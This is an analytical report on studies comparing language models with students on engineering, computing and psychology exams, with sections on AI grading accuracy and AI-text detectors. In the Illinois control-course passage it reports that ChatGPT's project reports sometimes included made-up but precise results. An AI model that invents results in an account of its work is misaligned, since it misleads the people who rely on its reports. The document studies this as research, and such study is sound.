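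To estimate how many courses the models would pass, the researchers compared these averages with pass thresholds of 50%, 60% and 70%. GPT-4 averaged at least 50% on the multiple-choice questions in 89% of the courses and on the written questions in 77%. For GPT-3.5, the figures were 70% and 50%. On multiple-choice questions, GPT-4 would pass 68% of the courses at the 60% threshold and 38% at the 70% threshold.

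Borges and colleagues also sorted the courses into nine programmes. The tested courses make up between a third and two thirds of the required courses in each. At the 50% threshold, GPT-4 passes every tested course in the physics bachelor's and the computer science master's. The paper's text gives 83% as the lowest share of courses passed in any programme, but its breakdown lists first-year engineering at 80%. At the 70% threshold, GPT-4 passes between 27% and 57% of the tested courses, depending on the programme.

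Passing a course in this sense is easier than earning the credit at EPFL. The researchers removed questions that needed a diagram or graph, and their final set excluded about 57% of the material they first collected. They also left out projects and laboratory work, which were among the tasks ChatGPT handled worst in Australia. Wrong answers lost no marks, though some EPFL courses deduct marks for them, and exam questions counted no more than homework. On the other hand, a student working on one assignment could put more effort into prompting than the study's eight fixed prompts allowed.

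The EPFL data include a small comparison of GPT-4 with students, on 197 questions. GPT-4 usually did well on the questions that students did well on. But it failed some questions on which students averaged between 50% and 90%, typically ones that involved mathematical derivations or long calculations. The comparison shows which kinds of question GPT-4 handles well, but not how it would rank in a class.

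### The 85% figure

GPT-4 gave a correct answer under at least one of the eight strategies for 85.1% of the questions. This is much higher than the 65.8% from majority voting, and is easy to misread as a mark a student could expect.

Counting a question as correct when any of the eight answers is right inflates the score, just as keeping the best of several runs does. A student who cannot tell which answer is right will do best by choosing the most common one, which gives a score of about 66%.

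Pure guessing shows how generous the measure is. On a question with four options and one right answer, a single blind guess succeeds 25% of the time. At least one of eight independent guesses succeeds with probability

1 − 0.75⁸ ≈ 0.90

so by the "any strategy" standard, eight rolls of a four-sided die would score 90%. GPT-4's eight answers are far from independent, and many of the EPFL questions were not multiple-choice, so luck does not explain most of its 85.1%. But some of the answers that count as correct are lucky ones, and the measure cannot separate them from the rest.

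Borges and colleagues present the figure as an upper estimate for a student who can recognise a right answer but not produce one. Some students can do this, but few could do it every time. The two figures differ by about 19 points. A student who recognised the right answer in half of the cases behind that difference, and never rejected a correct majority answer, would score about 75%.

### GPT-4 as a marker

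The written questions produced 33,904 answers. Human markers spent about five minutes on each answer they checked, so marking all of them by hand would have taken roughly 2,800 hours. GPT-4 graded them instead. It received the question, the official solution and the answer, and graded the answer as correct (1), mostly correct (0.66), mostly incorrect (0.33) or incorrect (0).

To check GPT-4's grading, 28 teaching staff from 11 courses graded 3,732 of the answers without knowing which model or prompt produced them. GPT-4's average grade was only 2.75% higher than theirs. This supports the overall average, but GPT-4 and the staff agreed much less on individual answers. GPT-4 gave the same grade to 61% of the answers the staff called correct and 65% of those they called mostly incorrect. Of the answers the staff called incorrect, it rated 74% as mostly incorrect, which gave them a third of the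 marks instead of none.

Since "correct" is the top grade, GPT-4 must have marked down the other 39% of the answers that the staff called correct. It therefore marked good answers too harshly and bad ones too leniently, and the two errors largely cancelled in the overall average but not within every course. GPT-4's average for a course differed from the staff's by 8.5% on average and by 26% in the worst case. A course that GPT-4 marked at 55% could easily belong below 50%, so the count of courses passed on written questions is much less certain than the count for multiple-choice questions, which GPT-4 did not mark.

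### Marks that crowd towards the middle

Newer models show the same pattern. Corsi, Abo-Tabik and colleagues (2026), in *Machine—human agreement in marking undergraduate assignments*, had GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash mark 761 psychology assignments from Cambridge, Manchester Metropolitan and Nottingham universities. Staff had already marked the assignments for the students' degrees. The researchers used a fifth of the assignments to choose the prompts and measured accuracy on the other 608.

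All three models pulled their marks towards about 60 out of 100. They nearly matched the staff on assignments that staff had marked between 60 and 64. On average, they gave 11.6 points more than staff to assignments that staff had marked below 50, and 11.9 points fewer to those at 70 or above, which earn a first-class mark. When the staff's marks for two assignments differed by 10 points, the models' marks typically differed by only 2.5 to 3.

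Some of this would happen with any second marker. A very high mark is partly good luck with the first marker, so a second marker will tend to give a lower one. If two markers spread their marks equally widely and their marks correlate at 0.7, a 10-point gap in the first marker's scores becomes a 7-point gap on average in the second's. Corsi and colleagues cite correlations between human markers from 0.47 to 0.93, which would shrink the gap to between 5 and 9 points. The models shrink it much further. Their marks are also less spread out than the staff's, at every university and for every model, so the crowding is not just an effect of using a second marker.

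The obvious remedies did not work:

- Averaging the three models was no more accurate than using the best one. They erred in the same direction on 63% of the assignments, against 19% if their errors had been independent.
- An explicit instruction to stop squeezing marks into the middle made no model more accurate, and made Claude less so.
- Stretching the marks mathematically restored their spread but enlarged the other errors too. Claude's average error rose from 6.7 points, after a simple correction for its general harshness, to 7.6.

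Repeating the marking doesn't help either, because each model gave almost the same marks every time. No single model suited all three universities. GPT-5.4's ranking of the assignments agreed best with the staff's at Cambridge and worst at Manchester Metropolitan. A check at one university, or in 11 courses at EPFL, is therefore weak support for using the same marker elsewhere.

When a language model marks both model and student answers, crowding in its marks can hide much of the difference between them. At the rate Corsi and colleagues found, a true lead of 20 points would appear as a lead of 5 or 6. Crowding also affects pass standards, because a weak assignment that staff would give 45 would get about 57, rising from a third-class mark to a lower second. At EPFL, GPT-4 gave partial credit to most of the answers that deserved none, even though it had an official solution to compare each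 answer with, unlike the models marking psychology.

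## Single engineering courses: thermodynamics, control, power and mining

The Australian and Swiss studies tested whether a chatbot would pass engineering courses, but not how it would rank among the students. Several lecturers have each compared a model's marks with their students' in a single course. The models' results range from a few points below the class average to above every student.

### A thermodynamics exam that most students failed

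Thermodynamics, the physics of heat, work and energy, is one of the harder subjects in an engineering degree. On 7 April 2025, 90 students at RPTU, a technical university in Kaiserslautern, Germany, took the exam for their first thermodynamics course. 58% failed and one earned an A. A few days later, Loubet, Zittlau and colleagues (2025), in *Superstudent intelligence in thermodynamics*, gave the same exam to o3, a reasoning model that OpenAI had just released, and it scored higher than every student.

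The exam has three problems and lasts 90 minutes. In the first, a rigid four-litre container holds 10 g of oxygen and 8 g of nitrogen, separated by a sliding piston. The container cools until the pressure is 1 bar and some of the oxygen has condensed. The last part asks what share of the oxygen is still vapour. One way to solve it is:

1. At 1 bar, liquid and gaseous oxygen exist together only at 90.1 K. The exam sheet gives this figure, and the nitrogen must have the same temperature.
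2. The nitrogen is still a gas, so the ideal gas law gives its volume, 2.14 litres. That leaves 1.86 litres for the oxygen, or 0.1859 cubic metres per kilogram.
3. The sheet gives the volume of a kilogram of liquid oxygen (0.0009 cubic metres) but not of the vapour. The ideal gas law gives 0.2343.
4. The vapour share x must produce the average volume from step 2, so x = (0.1859 − 0.0009) / (0.2343 − 0.0009) ≈ 0.79.

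No single formula answers the question, and a candidate has to see that the nitrogen determines how much room the oxygen has. Most of the marks are for steps like this. Loubet and colleagues write that a student could in principle earn an A without any numerical calculation, so o3 gained little from fast arithmetic.

The researchers told o3 in the prompt that it was an expert in thermodynamics and asked it to draw any plots the exam required. They then pasted in the three problems in German, one after the other, with no worked examples or course material. They ran the whole exam three times, with almost the same result each time, and marked the answers by hand in the same way as the students'.

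| Problem | Points | Subject | How o3 did |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15 | Two gases and a piston | Essentially no errors |
| 2 | 13 | Gas turbine with a heat pump | Lost points only for minor faults in its diagrams |
| 3 | 13.5 | Steam power cycle | One major mistake, on the properties of a liquid with constant density |

o3 scored above 90% of the 41.5 points. Its mistake in the third problem contradicts the abstract's claim that it solved all the problems correctly, but its lead over the students doesn't depend on that claim. Loubet and colleagues write that o3's score is in the range of the best they have seen in more than 10,000 similar exams since 1985.

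Contamination cannot explain this result, because the exam was new. The paper mentions no attempt to hide from the markers which answers came from o3, and the same group has estimated that experienced markers typically differ by about half a point on a problem. Differences in marking could affect a close comparison with the one A student, but not a comparison with the 52 students who failed. The exam had only three problems, so the result also depends on the choice of topics, and o3 might not have earned an A if more questions had covered constant-density liquids.

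### The same group's test in late 2024

A few months earlier, the same group had found that no model could reliably solve problems easier than these. In *Using large language models for solving thermodynamic problems*, Loubet, Zittlau and colleagues (2025) gave five models 22 text-only problems written for the study. Thirteen were simple, each about one change in a gas. The other nine were harder but still below exam level.

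GPT-4o averaged 87.1% on the simple problems and 55.2% on the advanced ones, the highest advanced score of the five models. GPT-4 averaged 88.6% and 47.5%. GPT-3.5 got 45.8% on the simple problems and gave no meaningful answers to the advanced ones.

On the advanced problems, the markers attributed 59% of GPT-4o's lost marks to losing track of the problem and 27% to wrong assumptions. Only one of its 264 half-point deductions was for a numerical error. Llama 3.1 and Mistral's le Chat lost more marks on arithmetic because they could not run code to do their calculations. Marks varied widely between repeated runs of the same problem.

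The rise from 55% to more than 90% probably understates the difference between GPT-4o and o3, because o3's exam was harder and included diagrams. Part of the improvement probably comes from o3's training as a reasoning model, which should help with errors like GPT-4o's losing track halfway through.

### Questions with diagrams

In *From Canonical to Complex*, Geißler, Bien and colleagues (2025) tested 19 models at the University of Würzburg on 50 multiple-choice questions in undergraduate thermodynamics, 33 in text and 17 with diagrams. The best was again o3, but its 82% was below the 95% the researchers had set as the accuracy a model would need to tutor students without supervision.

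The models averaged 67% on the text questions but only 32% on the diagrams, where guessing among four options would give 25%. On the diagrams, o3 got 76% and the next best model 54%. The models could usually read the axes and describe the shape of a curve, but they often failed to connect the shape with the physics. In a plot of pressure against volume, for example, the area under the curve is the work a gas does, and a student can often see at a glance which of two areas is larger.

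The 82% and the 90% are consistent. The Würzburg questions allow no partial credit, and their wrong options reflect common misconceptions. They also have no student marks for comparison, so o3 could fall short of the tutoring standard and still outscore a class on the same questions.

Circuit diagrams cause similar problems for some newer models. Guo, Opara and Chen (2026), in *Evaluation of Generative AI Models to Support Student Critical Thinking*, gave 360 circuit problems from a textbook to GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok-4.1. An assessor rated each answer from 0 to 4 on up to six skills, three of which apply only to problems with pictures. The table gives the share of answers with full marks on every skill that applied.

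| Model | No picture | Circuit diagram |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 91% | 75% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91% | 66% |
| Grok-4.1 | 85% | 41% |

These figures exaggerate the effect of diagrams, because an answer about a circuit diagram has to earn full marks on more skills. Every problem tests logical steps, choice of formula and accuracy. On these three skills, GPT-5 averaged 3.96 out of 4 without a picture and 3.78 with a circuit diagram, while Grok-4.1's average fell from 3.89 to 2.99. Diagrams therefore lowered GPT-5's scores slightly and Grok-4.1's substantially, unless the problems with diagrams were also harder in other ways.

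Guo and colleagues also warn that 28.6% of the problems were hard for all three models, but this is probably an error in the analysis. The group contains 103 problems with an average score of 1.97 out of 4. A perfect answer to a problem without a picture would average exactly 2 if the three picture skills were scored as zero. Between 103 and 107 problems had no picture, so the supposedly hard problems are probably these, which all three models solved almost perfectly.

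### A whole control course at Illinois

In *The Lazy Student's Dream*, Puthumanaillam, Bretl and Ornik had ChatGPT do all the work in a third-year course on aerospace control systems at the University of Illinois in autumn 2024. Control systems keep a machine, such as an aircraft, stable and on its intended path. The course had about 115 pieces of work, including 92 homework questions, two midterm exams, three programming projects and a final exam. The researchers used the free version of ChatGPT, which they describe as GPT-4.

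| Work | ChatGPT | Class average |
|---|---|---|
| Homework | 90.38% | 91.44% |
| Exams | 89.72% | 84.81% |
| Projects | 64.34% | 80.99% |
| Whole course | 82.24% | 84.99% |

ChatGPT and the class both earned a B overall. The figures are consistent with weights of 20% for homework, 50% for exams and 30% for projects. With those weights, ChatGPT trailed the class only because of the projects. Without them, it would have averaged 89.9%, about three points above the class.

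Each project required a working controller in Python and a technical report. ChatGPT's code usually did the basic job, but it handled errors poorly and didn't work well with the rest of the system. ChatGPT scored 58.5% on code and 65.8% on reports. Its reports described methods well but did not justify design decisions, and they sometimes included made-up but precise results. Puthumanaillam and colleagues don't say whether the graders knew which reports were ChatGPT's. If they did, that could have affected the report marks more than any others.

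The exams may have been easier for ChatGPT than a normal exam would be. The automatically graded part of the final consisted of homework questions with new numbers, and most of the written part came from the midterms with small changes. ChatGPT scored 97.4% on the automatically graded part and 86.5% on the written part. Students could prepare for this too, since they had the midterm solutions. When the researchers gave ChatGPT those solutions, its score barely changed.

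The 82.24% took more effort than copying questions into ChatGPT and handing in the first answer, which is what the title suggests. The researchers tried screenshots of the questions, then typed questions with simplified mathematical notation, then typed questions with the relevant lecture notes. They also compared a single attempt with several. For homework, they used the platform's right-or-wrong feedback to correct ChatGPT, and in the exams they asked it to check its mathematics.

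| Work | Screenshot, one attempt | Typed text, one attempt | Typed text, several attempts | Lecture notes, several attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Homework, one right option | 89.5% | 91.2% | 94.8% | 96.5% |
| Homework, numerical | 82.4% | 84.2% | 87.5% | 89.3% |
| Midterm exams | 85.3% | 86.7% | 88.8% | 89.8% |
| Final exam, written | 83.0% | 83.8% | 84.6% | 86.5% |
| Project code | – | 56.2% | 57.6% | 58.5% |
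| Project reports | – | 62.8% | 64.9% | 65.8% |

The study's headline course mark of 82.24% comes from the last column. If a student took ChatGPT's first answer each time, using screenshots for homework and exams and typed text for the projects, the same weights would give about 78%. That is still a pass, but it is seven points below the class. ChatGPT's lead on the exams would shrink from five points to about one.

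A student could not use ChatGPT in a supervised exam. Homework and projects make up half of the grade, and ChatGPT earned about 37 of those 50 points, compared with about 43 for the average student. An average student who used ChatGPT to cheat on the homework and projects would save a great deal of work but get a lower grade.

More elaborate prompts do not always help. At Würzburg, GPT-4o's accuracy on the text questions ranged from 36% to 54% across 17 prompts, and the simplest prompts did about as well as several that asked for structured reasoning. The lecture notes at Illinois may have helped because they contained the course's methods and notation.

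### Power engineering in Cork

Barry Hayes, a lecturer at University College Cork in Ireland, gave two chatbots the electrical power engineering exam that 61 of his students had sat in May 2024. He entered the questions with no further instructions and marked the answers with the same scheme as the students'. He reports in RTÉ's *The results astonished me* that GPT-4o mini, then the most widely used free version of ChatGPT, scored 90% and DeepSeek-R1 scored 94%, while the students averaged 63.8%.

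Hayes knew whose answers he was marking, but this could hardly explain a 26-point gap on an exam with a detailed marking scheme. He ran each model only once. He does not report the spread of the students' marks, so the models' percentile ranks are unknown. He also gave both models more advanced exams, including some at master's level, with mixed results. The models' answers contained strange errors and logical inconsistencies.

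GPT-4o mini is a smaller version of GPT-4o, which scored 55% on the advanced thermodynamics problems at about the same time. Undergraduate power engineering may rely more on standard calculations that appear many times in a model's training data. Success in one engineering course was a poor predictor of success in another.

### Mining engineering in the Philippines

The models did less well against students in mining engineering. In *Human-Referenced Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Arranz (2026) compared eight models with 100 students at the University of the Philippines Diliman. The 100 questions came from the quizzes and exams of an introductory course and had never been online. Each model answered them three times and was prompted to give only the letter of each answer.

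| Model | Average score |
|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 79.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 | 78.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 77.3 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 70.7 |
| Students | 68.5 |
| GPT-4o | 67.0 |
| GPT-4 | 66.7 |
| Gemini 1.5 | 65.7 |
| Gemini 1.0 | 50.7 |

The best three models ranked between the 80th and 84th percentiles of the students, and the best student scored 95. GPT-5 scored about 12 points higher than GPT-4 but ranked 41 percentiles higher (84th against 43rd) because so many students scored between the two.

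Taking each model's most common answer over the three runs, GPT-5 got 79 questions right and GPT-4 got 65. Arranz's statistical test compares the questions that only one of the two got right. Its result implies that GPT-5 got 21 questions right that GPT-4 missed, but that GPT-5, the newer model, missed 7 that GPT-4 got right.

The subject may explain the models' modest lead. Fourteen of the questions were on mining law and recent developments, and the models' training data probably contained less text about Philippine mining than about steam engines. Some students may also have used ChatGPT. They took the assessment online in the academic years 2022–2023 and 2023–2024, and Arranz does not describe how they were supervised.

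For seven of the eight models in Arranz's study, accuracy did not differ significantly between questions that tested recall and questions that required applying or analysing something. GPT-4 was the exception, but with eight such tests there is about a one in three chance that at least one will look significant by luck. The results therefore do not support the abstract's claim that the models have significant limitations in understanding complex problems that need higher-order thinking. Only six questions included diagrams, too few to test whether the models can read them.

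### From exam success to understanding

Loubet and colleagues draw a larger conclusion from o3's success. They have always maintained that their exam tests whether a student has understood thermodynamics, and they accept what follows if a machine excels in it. Their argument has this form:

1. A candidate who excels in the exam understands thermodynamics.
2. o3 excelled in the exam, under the same marking rules as the students.
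3. Therefore, o3 understands thermodynamics.

The second premise is reasonably secure, despite the mistake in the third problem. The first is harder to defend for a machine, because the lecturers' reasons for believing it come from teaching people. A student has worked through a limited number of problems and forgets many of them, so one who solves an unfamiliar problem has probably learned the principles. A language model has trained on far more worked problems than a student could read, and it might solve a new problem because that problem resembles many old ones. The exam could therefore be a weaker test of understanding for models than it is for students, for whom it could be a good one.

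Loubet and colleagues raise this objection themselves, asking whether the machine has learned the principles or mainly benefits from having seen so many applications. They leave this open, and they acknowledge that the result also raises the question of what understanding means.

Problems where the usual method gives the wrong answer can help separate the two explanations. In the late-2024 test, one of the simple problems described an adiabatic process, in which a gas exchanges no heat with its surroundings, but didn't specify that it was also reversible, meaning free of friction and other losses. Textbook exercises often combine the two, and all five models assumed reversibility in all three runs. In one answer to another problem, Llama 3.1 applied a gas law to a liquid as a "simplification for educational purposes". A candidate who matches problems to familiar templates would be expected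 to make such mistakes.

Later models do better on such problems but still make mistakes. OpenAI's o1-preview, an early reasoning model, scored 0.5, 4.5 and 3 out of 4.5 on the adiabatic problem in three runs. At Würzburg, one question described a gas compressed to half its volume within milliseconds. The standard formula for a slow, reversible compression multiplies the absolute temperature by 2^(2/3), about 1.59, but a sudden compression produces extra heat, so the true temperature is higher. The strongest models increasingly treated the formula's result as a minimum, as a good student would.

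*ThermoQA* (Düzkar, 2026) is a more recent test of 293 text-based calculation problems. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 94.1%, GPT-5.4 93.1% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 92.5%. A real compressor needs more work than an ideal one, so if the ideal one needs 100 kJ per kilogram of gas and the efficiency is 80%, the real one needs 100 / 0.8 = 125 kJ. The six models tested often multiplied by the efficiency instead, as one does for a turbine, which would give 80 kJ, less than the ideal compressor needs. Gemini 3.1 Pro also repeatedly used a formula that assumes constant specific heats, although the problems stated that they varied.

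Other errors in the same test have little to do with understanding. All six models did badly on component problems with the refrigerant R-134a, scoring between 44% and 63%. They had to recall the refrigerant's properties, which an engineer would look up in a table. The Kaiserslautern exam sheet supplies the data.

The compressor error is better evidence that the models lack understanding, but it is not decisive. Students also confuse adiabatic with reversible, which is why the Würzburg test includes that confusion in its wrong options. A lecturer would not conclude from one such slip that a student with an A understands nothing. If the models make these mistakes less often than good students, it would be odd to count them only against the models. Neither the Würzburg test nor ThermoQA has student marks, so nobody can yet make that comparison.

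Puthumanaillam and colleagues take the opposite view from Loubet's group. Because ChatGPT did so much worse on the projects than on the structured exams, they suggest that the exams may reward pattern recognition while the projects still measure understanding. The project marks are weak evidence for this, because students could run their controller, watch it fail and fix it, whereas the researchers used ChatGPT's code unchanged. A person who had to write a controller without running it would probably struggle too. ChatGPT's project reports are better evidence, because they lacked reasons for the design decisions.

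The Kaiserslautern result is best read as showing that o3 can apply the principles of a first thermodynamics course to new problems like those on the exam. This is much of what a lecturer means by saying that a student understands the subject. The lecturer would also expect a student's ability to carry over to unusual cases and to engineering practice, but the exam is weaker evidence of that for a model. Loubet and colleagues call it "bold" to extrapolate from exams to real engineering tasks, and they want engineers to keep mastering their discipline so that they can judge when to trust a machine's answer.

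Loubet and colleagues also describe their exam as a shortcut to Alan Turing's test, in which a machine counts as intelligent if a person who converses with it cannot tell it from a human. But the exam leaves out the conversation, in which a questioner can ask why a step is valid or change one condition and see whether the answer changes correctly. According to their exam sheet, students repeating the exam may have to take an oral re-examination. Giving o3 the same oral exam would test the argument better than another written one.

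## Blind marking of computer science exams at the Open University

Several of the engineering lecturers knew they were marking a chatbot's answers. Researchers at the Open University, a British distance-learning university, avoided this in computing exams by mixing ChatGPT's scripts with students' scripts and hiding who had written each one.

### Ninety scripts

In *Bob or Bot*, Richards, Waugh and colleagues (2024) used the end-of-module assessments of four computing modules, from introductory undergraduate to taught postgraduate level. They set the exercise up as an ordinary check on marking quality, with markers and candidates anonymous to each other. Each marker received 15 scripts, ten by students and five by ChatGPT. There were 90 scripts, or six such sets, so 30 came from ChatGPT.

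| Level | Threshold | ChatGPT's scripts |
|---|---|---|
| Introductory undergraduate | Distinction above 85% | All earned a distinction |
| All undergraduate modules | Pass above 40% | All passed |
| Taught postgraduate | Pass above 50% | None passed |

A beginner who handed in ChatGPT's answers would have received the highest class of result. All the undergraduate scripts passed and none of the postgraduate ones did, partly because postgraduate modules have a higher pass mark. A script worth 45% passes in an undergraduate module and fails in a postgraduate one, so a modest fall in quality could produce this difference.

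Like the 41 ChatGPT scripts in Lyon, five answers to the same exam paper are weak evidence of how the model would do on other papers. The researchers were worried about free tools, so the model was probably GPT-3.5.

### Why marks fell at higher levels

A larger follow-up, the Open University's *Developing robust assessment in the light of Generative AI developments*, helps to explain the pattern. It covered 59 questions of 17 types, such as essays, numerical answers and reflections on work, from 17 disciplines. The levels ran from Access courses, which prepare people for a degree, to the third undergraduate year. For each question, a marker graded two batches of eight scripts, each with five by students and three by ChatGPT (GPT-4). Of the 944 scripts, 354 were ChatGPT's. The student answers came from courses that ran before generative AI became common, so no student could have used it.

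ChatGPT passed 58 of the 59 questions, according to *Our Assessment Innovation Fund pilot with The Open University*, a summary by NCFE, the awarding body that paid for the study. Its marks were highest at Access level and fell in each later year, but did not vary by subject. If the decline continues beyond the third year, a weaker model would probably fail postgraduate modules first.

ChatGPT failed only one question, a consultancy role play in which students had to apply tools from the module to a client's situation. The marking guidance was specific, and the marker applied it strictly. A fluent but general answer earns few marks under such a scheme, though it might have passed under a vaguer one. Postgraduate questions probably require this kind of application more often, but a strict scheme could reveal the same weakness in a first-year module.

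GPT-4 kept up with the class on most of the graduate biomedical exams in Florida, so a postgraduate exam is not necessarily too hard for a language model. The failures in computing probably reflect the limits of a free chatbot in 2023 on one kind of assessment, and lecturers should not assume that chatbots would still fail a master's course today.

### What gave ChatGPT away

The university's computing school used its research on ChatGPT to prepare training for markers, the Open University's *Generative AI Staff Development*. It sorts the warning signs into four groups:

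- statements that sound convincing but turn out to be wrong or contradictory when checked
- answers that ignore limits or instructions in the question
- odd style, terminology or layout
- circumstances of the submission, apart from its text

None of these signs is proof on its own. The clearest cases are those where a student pastes in a sentence in which the chatbot calls itself an AI. Searching the web for matching text does not help, because a chatbot writes a new answer each time. The school therefore tells markers to decide on the balance of probabilities whether a student used a chatbot, and to respond to weaker suspicions with advice on study skills.

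Students make many of the same mistakes as chatbots. Mellor reports in *AI can pass almost all level 3 assessments, study finds* that superficial answers that drift away from the question are also common in weaker students' work. Students who write in a second language, cite sources badly or use permitted support software can also look suspicious.

The follow-up study tested whether the training helped. After it, markers caught considerably more of ChatGPT's scripts, except at Access level, but they also wrongly accused many more students. They told the researchers that they had begun to see signs of AI everywhere, and that looking for them added substantially to their workload. The extra catches are weak evidence that the training taught markers to tell ChatGPT's scripts from students' scripts, because markers who had only become more suspicious would also catch more of ChatGPT's scripts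 and accuse more students.

The researchers recommend rewriting questions instead of trying to detect AI use. The most robust question types, judged on both marks and detection, were role play, answers tailored to a particular audience, students' own observations and reflections on their work. Teachers often call these authentic assessments because they resemble tasks outside the university. ChatGPT could still pass most of them. Kofinas and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact Of Generative AI On Academic Integrity Of Authentic Assessments*, ran experiments at two British universities and found that making assessments authentic did not help to prevent or detect the use of AI. Together the two studies suggest that an authentic task may lower a chatbot's mark a little but will not prevent its use.

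In a March 2026 toolkit, the Open University (2026) advises its teachers to design assessments around how students work, since chatbots are very good at producing polished final products. This is more promising if a teacher sees some of the process, because a student can also ask a chatbot to write a diary of how the work was done.

### Two detectors and 500 honest students

Richards and colleagues also ran the scripts through two detection programs. One was a free detector built to recognise text from GPT-2, an OpenAI model released in 2019, and the other came from Turnitin, a company whose plagiarism software many universities use. Both identified every ChatGPT script, but they wrongly flagged different numbers of student scripts.

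Even with 30 out of 30 caught, the true detection rate could be as low as about 89%, which is still better than Turnitin's own figure. The University of Melbourne's *Turnitin's AI writing detection tool* reports that the company tested the program on about 7,000 documents and caught 84.2% of those written by AI. Other tools do far worse. *Catching the wrong students*, from the British higher education think tank HEPI, cites an evaluation of several detectors on 805 samples. They averaged 39.5% accuracy on unmodified AI text and 17.4% after simple attempts to disguise it. The Open University's two detectors probably had an easy task, because a chatbot wrote the whole of each script and nobody tried to disguise it.

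The catch rate also means little without the false-alarm rate, the share of honest scripts that a detector flags, because a program that flagged everything would catch every chatbot script. According to Campus Technology's *Turnitin* (2023), Turnitin puts its false-alarm rate below 1% for documents it scores as more than 20% AI-written, based on 800,000 samples written before GPT.

Suppose 500 honest students each hand in one essay, and the detector wrongly flags 1% of honest work. It will flag about five of them, and the chance that it flags nobody is only

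0.99⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 0.7%

If each student hands in ten essays, there will be about 50 false alarms. If the errors are independent, they would affect about 48 different students, nearly one in ten of the cohort. At a false-alarm rate of 5%, 25 honest students would come under suspicion if each student handed in just one essay.

A lecturer who sees a flag needs to know how likely it is to be wrong. Let H be the number of honest students, C the number who submit AI text, f the false-alarm rate and r the catch rate. Then

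share of flags that are wrong = fH / (fH + rC)

With 500 honest students, a false-alarm rate of 1% and Turnitin's catch rate of 84.2%, the result depends heavily on how many others cheat:

| Students who submit AI text | Caught | Honest students flagged | Share of flags that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4 | 5 | 54% |
| 25 | 21 | 5 | 19% |
| 120 | 101 | 5 | 5% |

The last row may be closest to the present. In Turnitin's data, 3.5% of submissions in spring 2023 were at least 80% AI-written. In Times Higher Education's *AI usage higher among American students, finds Turnitin* (2026), the share at American universities is 19.4%, or about 120 students in 620. Using the detector's flags to measure cheating is circular, and some of those students may have had permission to use AI. But if the figure is roughly right, most flags are now correct. The same five honest students still have to defend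 themselves, and their lecturer now has more reason to disbelieve them.

False alarms probably do not fall evenly across students. *A real-world test of artificial intelligence infiltration of a university examinations system* (Scarfe, Watcham and colleagues, 2024) cites evidence that detectors flag people who write English as a second language more often than native writers. If a detector tends to misclassify someone's style, it may flag that student every term. The flags would then not be independent, as assumed, and the 50 false alarms would fall on fewer students, some of them several times.

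Advance HE's *Assessment practices and student behaviours surrounding Generative AI* describes how the Open University team also ran Turnitin's detector on 10,725 student assessments from the summers of 2022 and 2023, and the number of flagged scripts rose. Shardlow and Latham (2023), in *ChatGPT in computing education*, report an Open University analysis in which men, younger students and those with weaker earlier qualifications were more likely to be flagged. These groups may use AI more, or they may write in ways that trigger the detector more, and the flags alone don't show which.

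Most students who use a chatbot mix its text with their own, which makes a detector's score harder to use. *'Inconsistent' AI detection 'should prompt assessment rethink'*, in Times Higher Education, reports a test in which Turnitin's score was often too high for essays with 15% to 40% AI text and consistently too low for essays with 70% to 100%. A lecturer who treated the score as a measure of guilt would tend to be too harsh on students who used a little AI text and too lenient on those who used a lot.

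### GPT-4 in Reading's real exams

The Open University's markers were taking part in a study, but markers at the University of Reading did not know that Scarfe and colleagues had entered GPT-4's work in real psychology exams in summer 2023. The university created accounts for 33 invented students, and two of the researchers, Scarfe and Roesch, submitted the answers on the day of each exam through the same systems that real students used.

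| Module | Format | Students' scripts | GPT-4's scripts | GPT-4's scripts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First year, module 1 | Short answers | 295 | 16 | 1 |
| First year, module 2 | Short answers | 294 | 16 | 2 |
| Second year, module 1 | Short answers | 253 | 14 | 1 |
| Second year, module 2 | Essay | 250 | 14 | 0 |
| Final year | Essay | 42 | 3 | 0 |

Students took all five exams online at home. For the short-answer papers, students had two and a half hours to answer four of six questions in up to 200 words each. For the essays, they had eight hours to write 1,500 words.

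The researchers used one standard prompt for each format. They asked GPT-4 for 160 words on the short answers, because it tended to write too much, and for 2,000 on the essays, because it wrote too little. If an essay still came out short, they asked it to continue and joined the pieces without smoothing the transitions. They deleted any reference list, adjusted the formatting of the essays and changed nothing else. They used every answer GPT-4 produced rather than selecting the best.

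Markers flagged four of the 63 scripts (6%) and mentioned AI in only two of them. The true detection rate could be from about 2% to 15%. Their department had told them to look for answers that seemed too good to be true, material from outside the course and references that did not support the claims. Some markers had pasted exam questions into ChatGPT themselves to compare its answers with suspicious scripts. All four flagged scripts came from short-answer papers, where the submission system had no similarity check. The essay system's check found nothing useful because GPT-4 does not copy passages. Markers of algorithms exams at ETH Zurich also failed to spot a model's answers.

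The low detection rate at Reading does not contradict the false accusations at the Open University. Reading's markers had more than a thousand scripts to grade and were not told to judge who wrote each one, while the Open University asked its markers about every script. When markers are asked, they catch more chatbot scripts but also suspect more honest students.

### The module where the students did better

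GPT-4's scripts earned higher median grades than the students' in four of the five modules. GPT-4's overall lead was just over five marks out of 100, or a little over half a degree class, and in one first-year module it was close to a whole class. Only 16% of students' scripts scored above GPT-4's median on the same module.

Scarfe and colleagues also report an 83.4% chance that GPT-4's scripts would outperform the same number of randomly chosen student scripts. They repeatedly drew a group of student scripts as large as GPT-4's group and compared the two medians, so the figure is not the chance that GPT-4 beats a particular student. Medians of 14 or 16 scripts vary much less than individual marks, so a group with a steady lead of a few points has the higher median nearly every time. The chance was close to 100% in four modules and 19% in the fifth, an unweighted average of about 84%.

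The fifth was the final-year module, where GPT-4's scripts ranked near the bottom of the class. The researchers suggest that the AI of the time struggled with the more abstract reasoning that final-year work requires, but they are cautious because they submitted only three scripts. Their caution is justified, since three scripts would do this badly about one time in five even if GPT-4's work were exactly as good as the students'.

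The level of study more likely explains the exception than the longer essays, which Times Higher Education's *AI exam answers undetected and outperform students at UK campus* gives as the reason. GPT-4 outperformed students in the second-year essay module, which had the same word limit, and ChatGPT's marks also fell with each year of study in the larger Open University study. Neither result shows that students would still outperform a newer model on final-year essays.

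Scarfe and colleagues think it very likely that markers also graded AI-written answers from real students without noticing, so GPT-4's lead over students who worked alone may be larger than measured. The Open University avoided this problem by using older student scripts, but this made the marking exercise artificial.

### The same essay tasks in 2024 and 2026

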